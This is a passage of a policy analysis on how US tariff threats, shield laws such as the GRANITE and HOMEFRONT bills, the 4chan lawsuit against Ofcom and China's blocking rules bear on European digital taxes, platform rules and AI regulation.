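In August 2025 Trump promised tariffs on any country with digital taxes, "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" that he considered discriminatory, along with restrictions on its access to American technology and chips, according to Beecher Local's *Trump goes on attack over digital services taxes, threatens tariffs* (2025). The threat could apply to European rules for online platforms and AI as well as to taxes. Limits on chip exports would also hurt a country's AI industry directly, unlike tariffs on goods such as handbags.

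On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. The EU had given final approval to its trade deal the day before (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). Trump wrote that the tariff would override trade deals and apply immediately "if they proceed" (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*).

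Those last words suggest that Trump meant new taxes, and Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reads the threat that way. Stan thinks Trump would also punish countries that keep existing taxes. The difference matters to Britain, whose exporters are at risk according to Ingham (2026), *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*. It also matters to governments that have not yet decided. About half of the OECD's European members have adopted, announced or proposed a DST, according to Tax Foundation figures in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. Poland, for example, has been planning one.

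Trump could not easily carry out the threat at once. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had ruled that the emergency powers law behind most of his tariffs did not authorise them. Another section of the Trade Act allows a general tariff of up to 15% for 150 days. A 1930 law allows tariffs of up to 50% in response to discrimination. Section 301 sets no maximum rate, but it requires an investigation.

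That investigation no longer has to take a year. In March 2026, USTR opened cases against 60 economies over goods made with forced labour. It concluded them in June and imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% in July. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) describes these cases as part of a series that USTR finished in record time. Also in July, USTR imposed a 25% tariff on Brazil after investigating complaints about digital trade, ethanol and other issues. A government facing a Section 301 case today has less reason than France had in 2020 to expect a long suspension of tariffs.

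The United States has not so far carried out its tariff threat over DSTs. USTR had six investigations under way or finished by the autumn of 2026, and none concerned DSTs. TaxProf Blog's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariffs in Response to European DSTs* (2026) suspected at the time that the threat was meant to make noise. It may still have discouraged new taxes, but this would be hard to detect because governments don't announce taxes they have quietly dropped. Aslak Berg, quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (2026), objected that the United States was making access to its market depend on other countries' obedience. The EU also sets conditions for access to its market, but it generally applies them to the companies that want to sell there, while Trump's tariff would fall on every exporter in the targeted country.

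The Commission has looked for a levy that would be harder to call discriminatory. In July 2025 it left a digital tax out of its proposals for funding the EU budget and suggested a yearly charge on every company that does business in the EU and has turnover above €100 million, regardless of industry or nationality. The largest companies would pay €750,000. A company that just meets the threshold for France's digital tax owes that much to France alone (3% of €25 million), so the charge would cost Google very little. Most of the money would come from ordinary European companies, many of which opposed the charge, and the proposal needed every member state's approval.

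### Why some governments gave way

Dependence on the American market explains Canada's decision better than it explains the other countries' decisions. In 2024 the United States bought about 76% of Canada's goods exports, compared with about 20% of India's, 16% of Britain's and 8% of France's. A broad tariff could cause a recession in Canada, and a DST could not plausibly raise enough revenue to make up for that. But India depended on American customers only slightly more than Britain did, so dependence cannot explain why India repealed its tax and Britain did not.

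Revenue also mattered. By 2025, Britain and France had collected their taxes for about five years and relied on them in their budgets. For Canada, repeal mostly meant giving up revenue that it had forecast but not yet received. New Zealand similarly dropped a DST bill in May 2025, before it had collected anything. India is again an exception, since it had collected its advertising levy for nine years, though USTR's estimates suggest it took far less from American companies than the British or French taxes did.

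The two countries that repealed their taxes also faced a demand they could meet quickly and on their own, during trade talks they badly wanted to succeed. Britain was in such talks too, but it offered other things instead. France was not negotiating for itself. With only four countries, several explanations fit the pattern equally well, and any ranking of their importance is a guess.

Canada and India each met an American demand and soon faced higher tariffs for other reasons. Their experience may make the next government less willing to give way, because a threat works only if the other side believes that complying will end it. By late 2025, governments had little reason to believe that.

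The French tax was also protected because the officials who negotiated with Washington could not repeal it. The AI Act has less of this protection. The Commission cannot change the Act's text without the European Parliament and the member states, but it both negotiates the EU's trade deals and decides whether to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models.

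## Tariff threats over European platform rules

The European Commission, which negotiates trade for the EU, also enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. It can therefore fine American technology companies while asking Washington for lower tariffs. Since February 2025 President Trump has repeatedly threatened to punish the EU for such fines. The Commission has kept imposing them, but they have been small for companies of this size, and the largest DMA fine came more than a year late.

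### What the law requires

The Digital Markets Act binds companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. To qualify, a company must have had EU sales of at least €7.5 billion a year for three years running, or have a market value of at least €75 billion. It must also run a "core platform service", such as a search engine, an app store or a social network, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must let competitors' products work with theirs, and let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. They may not favour their own services in search results. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. It doesn't have to prove that a gatekeeper dominates its market or has harmed anyone. This is a central complaint in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against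 Discriminatory EU Policies*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF. The seven gatekeepers are Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft from the United States, ByteDance from China, and Booking from the Netherlands.

### The threats of 2025

On 21 February 2025 Trump ordered officials to look for foreign rules that discriminated against American technology companies. His memorandum named the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal and harmful content, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). Two months later the Commission imposed its first DMA fines. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from pointing customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising.

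The trade deal of July 2025 did not settle the dispute over platform rules. The joint statement setting out its terms said little about digital services, as Deccan Herald noted, but the two sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", leaving each to decide what "unjustified" meant. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, later said that the deal promised American companies "fair treatment", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The Commission maintained that it had conceded nothing about its platform laws. Within days of the statement, Trump threatened new tariffs over digital rules. According to Euronews, this alarmed Brussels more than his earlier threats because officials had taken those for bargaining tactics, and by August the bargaining was supposed to be over.

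In September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under the EU's older antitrust law for favouring its own advertising technology. Trump threatened a Section 301 case the same day. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers that lower tariffs on European steel would depend on changes to the EU's digital rules. Less than two weeks later the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA.

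Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported that on 16 December the US Trade Representative's office named nine European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral AI, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. All of them sell services, so the threat went beyond the usual tariffs on goods. Mistral, a French company, is the only one whose main business is developing AI models. A threat to its American sales might give the French government a reason to argue for leniency in Brussels. It could also have the opposite effect, because a European developer that loses American customers depends more on European ones.

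USTR extended its warning to other countries that adopted "an EU-style strategy". Britain and Japan already have laws similar to the EU's, and Brazil and South Korea have considered them. The United States could also hope that threatening the EU would stop other governments from copying EU rules.

### The Supreme Court ruling and the turn to Section 301

Trump was then imposing most of his tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. He could use it to announce a tariff one week and charge it the next. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with such tariffs for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland, and the European Parliament froze its work on the trade deal.

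On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Trump replaced the invalidated tariffs with a general 10% tariff under the 150-day provision of the Trade Act. The change put the trade deal in doubt. According to Euronews, the Commission estimated in March that 7% of EU exports faced tariffs above the 15% ceiling Washington had promised.

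The temporary tariff would lapse on 24 July, so the administration needed another legal basis for tariffs by then. It could still impose them on national security grounds, but only on particular products, such as steel or cars. Section 301 allows tariffs at any rate on all of a country's goods, for years, once USTR finds an unfair foreign practice. USTR soon said it would use Section 301 investigations to pursue many of the aims of Trump's emergency tariffs, according to Thompson Hine (2026), a law firm.

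One set of cases concerned forced labour. The resulting tariffs were to cover more than 99% of American imports, according to the American Action Forum's *The New Section 301 Tariff Regime* (2026). It is hard to believe that USTR independently found nearly all of America's suppliers at fault just as the old tariffs were expiring. The findings provided the legal basis for a general tariff.

The Supreme Court's ruling made it harder for Trump to impose tariffs quickly, but it gave his officials a new reason to look for foreign practices to object to. Europe's digital rules were an obvious candidate because the administration had been complaining about them for a year.

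A separate set of cases, over excess capacity in manufacturing, also led to a proposed tariff on the EU and is easily confused with the platform dispute. USTR opened those investigations on 11 March 2026, more than four months before the Google fine, against 16 economies with large trade surpluses or underused factories, according to its Federal Register notice (2026). On 25 November it proposed tariffs on 14 of them. The EU's rate would be 15%, including ordinary customs duties, and USTR would hold a hearing on 25 January 2027 before any of the tariffs took effect, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026).

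That 15% matches the ceiling in the 2025 deal and is not retaliation for the DMA. Greer said he was keeping to the rates he had negotiated, and Cambodia and Bangladesh, which have no comparable platform law, would pay 18%.

### The Google fine and the announced investigation

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for using its search engine and its Google Play app store to steer consumers towards its own services. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the law forced the company to remove search features that Europeans liked, such as instant prices for hotels and flights.

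Greer objected the same day. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) also criticised two other recent DMA actions, on Android and Google Search, as "de facto forced technology transfer". These actions already affect AI. In January the Commission had begun to specify how Google must give competing AI assistants access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses, and which competitors, including chatbot developers, should receive Google's search data.

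On 24 July Trump announced an immediate trade investigation, said the penalties against American companies would be "entirely reversed", and predicted a "substantial" tariff on the EU (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Even a modest tariff could cost far more than Google's fine. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, so each percentage point added to the tariff on all those goods would raise about €5.3 billion a year if trade stayed the same, six times the fine.

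But opening a Section 301 case requires a request for consultations and a published notice, not just a presidential post. In the manufacturing cases, USTR issued both within a week. By early December 2026 there was no sign that it had taken either step over the DMA, and neither the reversal nor the tariff that Trump predicted had followed. ITIF (2026) wrote in July that the administration "is initiating" an investigation, which matched Trump's stated intention but no known legal proceeding.

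The administration had reasons to delay opening a formal case. A case would set a 12-month deadline and require public hearings, where American companies that import from Europe could object. Any resulting tariff might also exceed the 15% ceiling, which USTR was still observing in November. Trump can avoid these problems by threatening a case without opening one, though the threat becomes less believable each month.

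### Relief on steel as the price of leniency

The United States has also used existing tariffs as leverage. In October 2026 it renewed a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless the Commission softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner. Two people told POLITICO that the Commission had passed the message on to national governments. The Commission declined to comment. The report rests on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with what Lutnick said publicly eleven months earlier.

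This kind of linkage suits the administration after the Supreme Court's ruling. The steel tariffs rest on a national security law that the ruling did not affect, so Washington can refuse to reduce them without opening a new investigation. The trade deal was under pressure on 1 December, with steel tariffs at 50%, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).

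The offer is weaker than a threat of new tariffs in one respect, because European steelmakers have faced the 50% rate since June 2025 and would be no worse off if the Commission refused. But the offer gives them a reason to lobby against a law that has nothing to do with steel, much as China's pressure on Airbus turned the company against the airline carbon charge.

### Whether the law discriminates

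ITIF published its case for retaliation in June 2026. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American, as are nearly all the services that the DMA covers. ITIF argues that the law bans conduct without letting companies show that the conduct benefits consumers, and that it forces them to share technology with competitors, including Chinese ones. It recommends negotiating first and using Section 301 only as a last resort. Greer had said in April that the Commission was discussing the DMA with Washington for the first time. ITIF's donors include Google, Amazon and other technology companies. Its conclusions favour them, which is a reason to check its claims, although its count of the gatekeepers is correct.

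The Commission replies that its rules apply equally to every company in the single market and that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its economy. In August 2025 it pointed out that its last three DSA decisions had concerned AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, all Chinese-owned. Those decisions are fair evidence that the Commission applies the DSA evenly, but they don't show the same for the DMA, which it has so far enforced against Apple, Meta and Google.

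Equal rules can still produce unequal results when most of the largest companies come from one country, so a better test of bias is whether the EU drew the boundaries to leave its own companies out. The Americans have a point about Spotify, which was worth more than €75 billion in 2025 and has enough European users to meet the law's threshold, but falls outside the DMA because music streaming is not among the listed services. Defenders of the law can answer that an app store decides how thousands of other businesses reach their customers, though musicians might say the same of Spotify. But lawmakers who wanted to protect European companies would probably not have written thresholds that included Booking.

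AI laws will face the same complaint. ITIF counts 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones, and Europe produced only a handful. Any law that applies only to the most advanced models will therefore bind mostly American developers, even if its wording is neutral.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate against economic coercion by other countries. The Commission proposed it in December 2021, while China was blocking goods from Lithuania over the opening of a Taiwanese office there. The law defines coercion as applying, or threatening to apply, a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Trump's promise to reverse the fines through tariffs seems to meet that definition, even if he never carries it out.

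The Commission first examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where member states' ministers vote, to confirm the finding. This should normally take another eight to ten weeks. Confirmation requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission then asks the other government to stop and tries to settle the dispute by negotiation, mediation or adjudication. If this fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures unless a committee of member states blocks them. If the examination and the Council's decision both took their normal maximum time, about six months would pass before the EU made its formal request.

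The EU's countermeasures can go well beyond tariffs. It can exclude foreign companies from public contracts, restrict their services and investments, or suspend some of their intellectual property rights. The United States is more exposed in services than in goods. According to ITIF, it sold the EU more than $191 billion of digitally deliverable services in 2022 and had a surplus of $104 billion. But Europe relies on American companies for roughly 90% of its cloud infrastructure, so restricting them would quickly hurt European customers.

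The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when President Macron called for its use in response to Trump's threat of tariffs over Greenland. Trump withdrew the threat four days after making it, before the Commission had opened an examination. The possibility of European retaliation may have contributed, but financial markets had also fallen sharply and NATO's secretary general had offered Trump talks on Arctic security.

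Member states disagree about how much they are willing to risk. Germany and Italy sell heavily to the United States and together have nearly a third of the EU's population. With two smaller allies, such as Hungary and the Czech Republic, they could stop the Council from confirming a finding of coercion. European governments also need American weapons and intelligence for the defence of Ukraine, and the Anti-Coercion Instrument gives them no protection if Trump retaliates by withholding that support.

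They had also already accepted most of the tariffs. Two days before the temporary tariff lapsed in July 2026, Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) reported that the EU was ready to tolerate its replacement. Calling a 15% tariff coercion would have been awkward after agreeing to it in writing. The steel offer is also hard to call coercion, because the United States introduced those tariffs for other reasons and could argue that declining to remove them is not a threat. The instrument's definition covers measures that a country is already applying, so a lawyer could rebut this argument, but it would still give reluctant governments an excuse not to act.

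### Whether enforcement softened

The first DMA fine came two months after Trump's memorandum, so the nearest comparison from before it is with fines under the older antitrust law. The table shows the Commission's main competition fines on American platforms since 2024, each also given as a share of the company's worldwide revenue in its previous financial year.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Share of revenue |
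|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Apple | Antitrust | €1.8bn | 0.5% |
| November 2024 | Meta | Antitrust | €798m | 0.6% |
| *February 2025* | *Trump's memorandum* | | | |
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500m | 0.15% |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200m | 0.14% |
| September 2025 | Google | Antitrust | €2.95bn | 1.0% |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890m | 0.25% |

The antitrust fines did not shrink after the threats began. Relative to company revenue, Google's September 2025 fine was larger than either of the 2024 fines. The DMA fines were much smaller, at a fortieth or less of the legal maximum, but most DMA duties only began to apply to these companies in March 2024, whereas the antitrust cases covered many years of conduct. The Commission did not become obviously more lenient between the first DMA case and the latest. Google's DMA fine took about twice as long as Apple's and was 1.7 times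 as large a share of revenue.

The threats may have kept DMA fines low from the start. In March 2025, a month before the first two fines, Reuters reported that the Commission planned modest penalties, partly to avoid provoking Trump. Reuters's sources also cited the short duration of the breaches and a preference for changing companies' behaviour over punishing them, either of which could explain the amounts.

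There is better evidence that the pressure affected timing. The Commission opened its DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024, with a legal target of reaching a decision within 12 months. It took 13 months for Apple and Meta and 28 for Google. In September 2025 it postponed Google's antitrust fine for several days, reportedly because the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, feared the fine would endanger the trade deal with Washington.

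The longer delay could have other causes, since Google kept proposing changes to its search results and the Commission had to test them with competitors. But the timing suggests that the Commission may have been waiting for the tariff deal. The Council gave final approval to the EU's tariff commitments on 25 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026), and the Commission fined Google four weeks later. Trade tensions had not eased by then, as the White House announced its replacement tariffs on the day of the fine.

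The threats have not visibly changed what the Commission demands. The fines enforce central duties of the DMA, and in its 2026 actions on Android and search the Commission goes further than in the early cases by telling Google how to open its products to competitors. Companies have mostly changed their practices. Apple and Meta both went to court over their fines, but Apple rewrote its European app store terms in June 2025, and Meta agreed to offer users less personalised advertising from January 2026.

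Delay can still help a platform a great deal, because competitors may not survive long enough to benefit from the decision. The Commission left Google's equivalent case undecided for 15 months after Apple had to change its terms for app developers. The DMA sets no penalty for missing the 12-month target, so the Commission could give Washington time without amending the law or admitting that it had made a concession.

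## American shield laws against foreign online safety rules

American courts can resist a foreign rule by refusing to help the foreign government collect its fines, which costs less than retaliating with tariffs on that country's exports. Since 2025 American politicians have tried to strengthen this defence with new laws, some of which could also cover foreign rules on AI.

### The SPEECH Act

In 2003 the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld published a book accusing a Saudi banker, Khalid bin Mahfouz, of financing terrorism. He sued her in London, although only 23 copies had sold in England. English law presumed that a damaging statement was false unless the defendant proved it true. American law usually makes the claimant prove that the statement was false, and public figures must also show that the defendant knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. Ehrenfeld refused to take part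 in the case, and the English court ordered her to pay damages.

Congress responded with the SPEECH Act of 2010, which it passed unanimously, according to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). Under the Act, an American court may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the claimant proves that the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or that the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. The claimant must also prove that the foreign court had jurisdiction by American standards. If the case concerns something a website's users posted, the claimant must show that the judgment is consistent with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for such posts.

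In 2013 a federal appeals court applied the test to a Canadian judgment of about C$427,000 against a blogger in Mississippi. The court refused to enforce it because Canadian law protected speech less than American law did and the claimants hadn't shown that they would have won in Mississippi.

A defendant can also sue first for a declaration that the judgment is unenforceable. But the Act covers only defamation, so it doesn't help a website that a foreign regulator has fined.

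### 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom

The British Online Safety Act of 2023 requires websites with users in Britain to assess the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board whose users post anonymously, for its risk assessment and worldwide revenue. 4chan did not supply them. In August 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that the Online Safety Act was unenforceable against them, as Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) explains.

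Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October for withholding the information, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

Ofcom relied on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which protects foreign governments and their agencies from American lawsuits unless an exception applies. The forums invoked the exception for commercial activity. According to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void*, they argued that Ofcom's activity was commercial because only private parties can lawfully moderate content in the United States. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He found that Ofcom had acted as a regulator and that the forums were using American courts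 "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

Ofcom won the case, but the judge explained why it might never collect its fines. Because the forums say they have no presence abroad, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court for help. Such courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they don't have to enforce foreign penalties at all. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, argues that this ends the matter in practice. However, the judge's remarks are not binding, and the judge did not decide whether the British rules violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

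That argument is weakest against the largest fine, because in 2025 the US Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. 4chan might fall below that threshold, but an American court could hardly call age checks for pornography foreign to American law. 4chan could still rely on the rule against enforcing foreign penalties, which does not depend on free speech law.

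Ofcom has had trouble collecting from other websites too. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of parliament in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act. Of the sites that hadn't paid, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Dawes said only that Ofcom might eventually have to give up on the money if foreign courts got in the way, though Byrne calls her evidence an admission of defeat. Ofcom also partly succeeds when a site blocks British visitors, because British children can then reach it only by disguising their location.

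Unpaid fines are a poor measure of the Act's influence on American companies. Ofcom sent at least 197 notices to the United States between February 2025 and April 2026, and Byrne counts only four public refusals. He infers that the other 193 apparently obeyed. Some may have quietly ignored the notice, but companies with business in Britain have good reason to comply. Meta, X and TikTok went to a British court to challenge Ofcom's demands for data on their content moderation and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

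Ofcom can also ask a British court to make internet providers block a website, which requires no American help. But the State Department set up freedom.gov to route Europeans around such blocks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*.

### The FTC's warning and the visa bans

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warned large technology companies that they could break American law by complying with foreign governments' demands. His letter named the Online Safety Act, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Investigatory Powers Act, the British law behind the order to Apple.

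The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises secure encryption and then weakens it for a foreign government, it may be deceiving its customers. Ferguson applied similar reasoning to speech. The Record quotes him as writing that Americans do not expect to be "censored to appease a foreign power".

The FTC chair was mainly worried that companies would simplify compliance by adopting one policy worldwide, as Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) explains. His letter therefore objects to the de facto Brussels effect. Unlike a blocking statute, it doesn't forbid companies to obey European law in Europe, so they can satisfy both sides by treating European users differently where the product allows it.

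A court might not accept Ferguson's theory. A company could avoid the charge of deception by telling customers about a change in advance, although the FTC might still call the change unfair. Platforms also have a First Amendment right to choose what they publish, and they could argue that this includes choosing to follow European standards.

On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X under the DSA, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, who had championed the DSA as an EU commissioner. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid.

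None of them could have withdrawn the fine, because Breton had left the Commission in 2024 and the other four had never had a vote there. The bans could influence European policy only by frightening people who might want to visit or live in the United States. Ahmed, who is British, already lived there. He sued to stop the government from detaining and deporting him, but a federal judge dismissed his case in September 2026, according to CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026).

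A bill in Congress would make such bans mandatory for some foreign officials. They would become inadmissible and deportable if they took part in conduct that would have violated the First Amendment in the United States, according to Congress Docket's *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025*. A committee sent the bill to the full House in April 2026. The bill targets government officials, so it would probably not have covered the four campaigners.

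### Bills to let Americans sue foreign regulators

After Ofcom's first fine, Byrne proposed a law that he called the GRANITE Act. It would combine a shield, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign censorship, with a right to sue the foreign regulator. He then helped write the first bill, in Wyoming. The main versions differ in what a successful plaintiff could win:

| Bill | Right to sue the regulator | Remedy | Status in late 2026 |
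|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming GRANITE Act (2026) | Yes | $1 million per violation, or 10% of the defendant's American revenue | Passed the state House 46–12, stalled in the Senate |
| Wyoming redraft for 2027 | No | None, shield only | Working draft |
| Federal GRANITE Act | Yes | Declaration that the demand is unenforceable | Introduced in both houses of Congress |
| HOMEFRONT Act | Yes | Declaration, injunction, legal fees and $25,000 | Introduced in the House |

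A similar bill in West Virginia did not advance. In July 2026 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model laws for states, adopted a version with only the shield. New Hampshire legislators plan to consider it in 2027, according to *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026).

Sovereign immunity is the main obstacle for the states, because they cannot override the federal law that grants it. Wyoming's sponsors dropped the right to sue from their bill after some legislators found it problematic (Byrne, 2026, *The Diet GRANITE Act*). Congress can change the federal law. The federal GRANITE Act would add an exception to the immunity statute, and the HOMEFRONT Act would set the whole statute aside for these lawsuits. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

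As written, the HOMEFRONT Act might not cover Ofcom's fines against 4chan or a European Commission fine under the AI Act. It defines a foreign order as one "issued by a foreign court", but Ofcom and the Commission impose their own fines. Byrne (2026), in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act*, supports the bill but recommends adding foreign states to the definition.

Even without the gap, the damages would be small. If all 197 recipients of Ofcom's notices won $25,000 each, Ofcom would owe about $4.9 million, roughly 5% of its £72 million annual online safety budget. Byrne thinks the expense and embarrassment of an American lawsuit would deter regulators even without damages.

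Supporters of shield laws argue that a threat can silence people even when nobody could enforce it. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that platforms typically use one set of terms worldwide, so a European demand affects what Americans can read. But it doubts that private lawsuits are the ideal remedy and prefers declarations to damages, because damages could attract opportunistic claims.

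The case against these bills is that American courts can already refuse to enforce foreign fines, and that other countries could respond by removing the immunity of American agencies. The United States would have a lot to lose, because it applies its own sanctions and securities laws abroad more aggressively than almost any other country. Defenders of the British law can also point out that a website can check the ages of British visitors only, or block them, without changing anything for Americans.

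### Which AI duties could count as censorship

The federal GRANITE Act covers a foreign law that restricts expression, targets expression because of its content or speaker, or compels disclosures that would reasonably discourage it. An American court's recognition of the law must also conflict with the First Amendment. Byrne thinks the Act would protect "AI model development" and counts the EU AI Act among the recent defeats for free speech. But under the second condition, whether the GRANITE Act covers the EU AI Act depends on whether American courts would let an American government impose the same duties, which varies by duty.

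Rules about what a model may tell its users are the most exposed to shield laws. A government that forbade a chatbot to criticise a religion would be restricting content, much like one that censored a newspaper. Developers can argue that they make editorial choices when they train a model to answer some questions and refuse others, and users have their own right to receive information. A bill that a Senate committee approved in September 2026 treats AI providers as speech intermediaries alongside broadcasters and social media platforms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. The bill concerns coercion by American officials, so it wouldn't protect providers from EU regulators. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing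 a case over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat it as such.

Duties to test a model or protect it from theft look more like ordinary product safety rules. A developer can find out whether its model could break into a computer network without publishing anything. American courts have treated computer code as speech, but they also let governments regulate what code does. The free speech objection becomes stronger if a developer that finds a danger must then stop the model from discussing certain subjects, because the testing duty then becomes a rule about outputs.

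Compelled disclosure is harder to classify. The GRANITE campaign began with a dispute over disclosure, since Ofcom's first fine punished 4chan for withholding information. American governments may generally require companies to disclose plain facts about their products if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and isn't too burdensome. Courts are more suspicious when a company has to give an opinion on a controversial subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that websites report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The same court ruled that California probably could not make X report how it defines and handles hate speech and disinformation. But in August 2026 a judge dismissed X's challenge to a New York law that requires platforms to disclose how they monitor such content, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s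 X* (2026).

An AI incident report mostly contains facts, such as when an agent broke into a company's network and what it took. American law already requires drug companies to report side effects and carmakers to report defects. A developer that reports confidentially to a regulator also doesn't have to tell the public anything. A safety assessment also contains opinions, such as how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon and whether that risk is acceptable. A developer could object that the government is making it adopt an official view of what is dangerous. The HOMEFRONT Act supports this objection less than the GRANITE Act does, because the only disclosures the HOMEFRONT Act names are of user information.

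A large developer that won the argument would still have to pay in Europe. Alexandersson (2026) makes this point in *GRANITE ACT* about social media companies with European subsidiaries, and Byrne accepts that global companies would have to consider leaving Europe to benefit fully. The small developers that a shield could protect can rarely afford to build the most advanced models, which are subject to the AI Act's strictest duties. A large developer might still sue for a declaration that a European duty violates the First Amendment, because such a ruling would give Washington a stronger argument in trade talks.

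## China's laws against foreign jurisdiction and the dispute over AI chips

The American shield bills would protect companies that have already decided to disobey a foreign regulator. The Chinese government, by contrast, has been able since April 2026 to forbid anyone to help enforce a foreign measure it considers improper, and to freeze the Chinese assets of foreigners who help enforce one. It has used this power against two European investigations. In its larger dispute with the United States over AI chips, it has gained more by withholding rare earths than by using any of its blocking laws.

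### The laws of 2020 and 2021

China's first measure was the Unreliable Entity List, created in September 2020 for foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers or suppliers without a commercial reason. The government can bar listed companies from trading with China or investing there.

China's Ministry of Commerce followed with blocking rules in January 2021. The *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021) cover foreign laws that wrongly stop Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country, as American secondary sanctions do. A Chinese company that meets such a restriction must report it within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance, though companies can apply for exemptions, and a company that loses money because somebody else complied can sue. As under the British Act of 1980, nothing is forbidden until the government issues an order, and for five years it issued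 none. Fortune's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) reports that Beijing criticised American sanctions but quietly let its largest companies obey them to keep their access to American finance.

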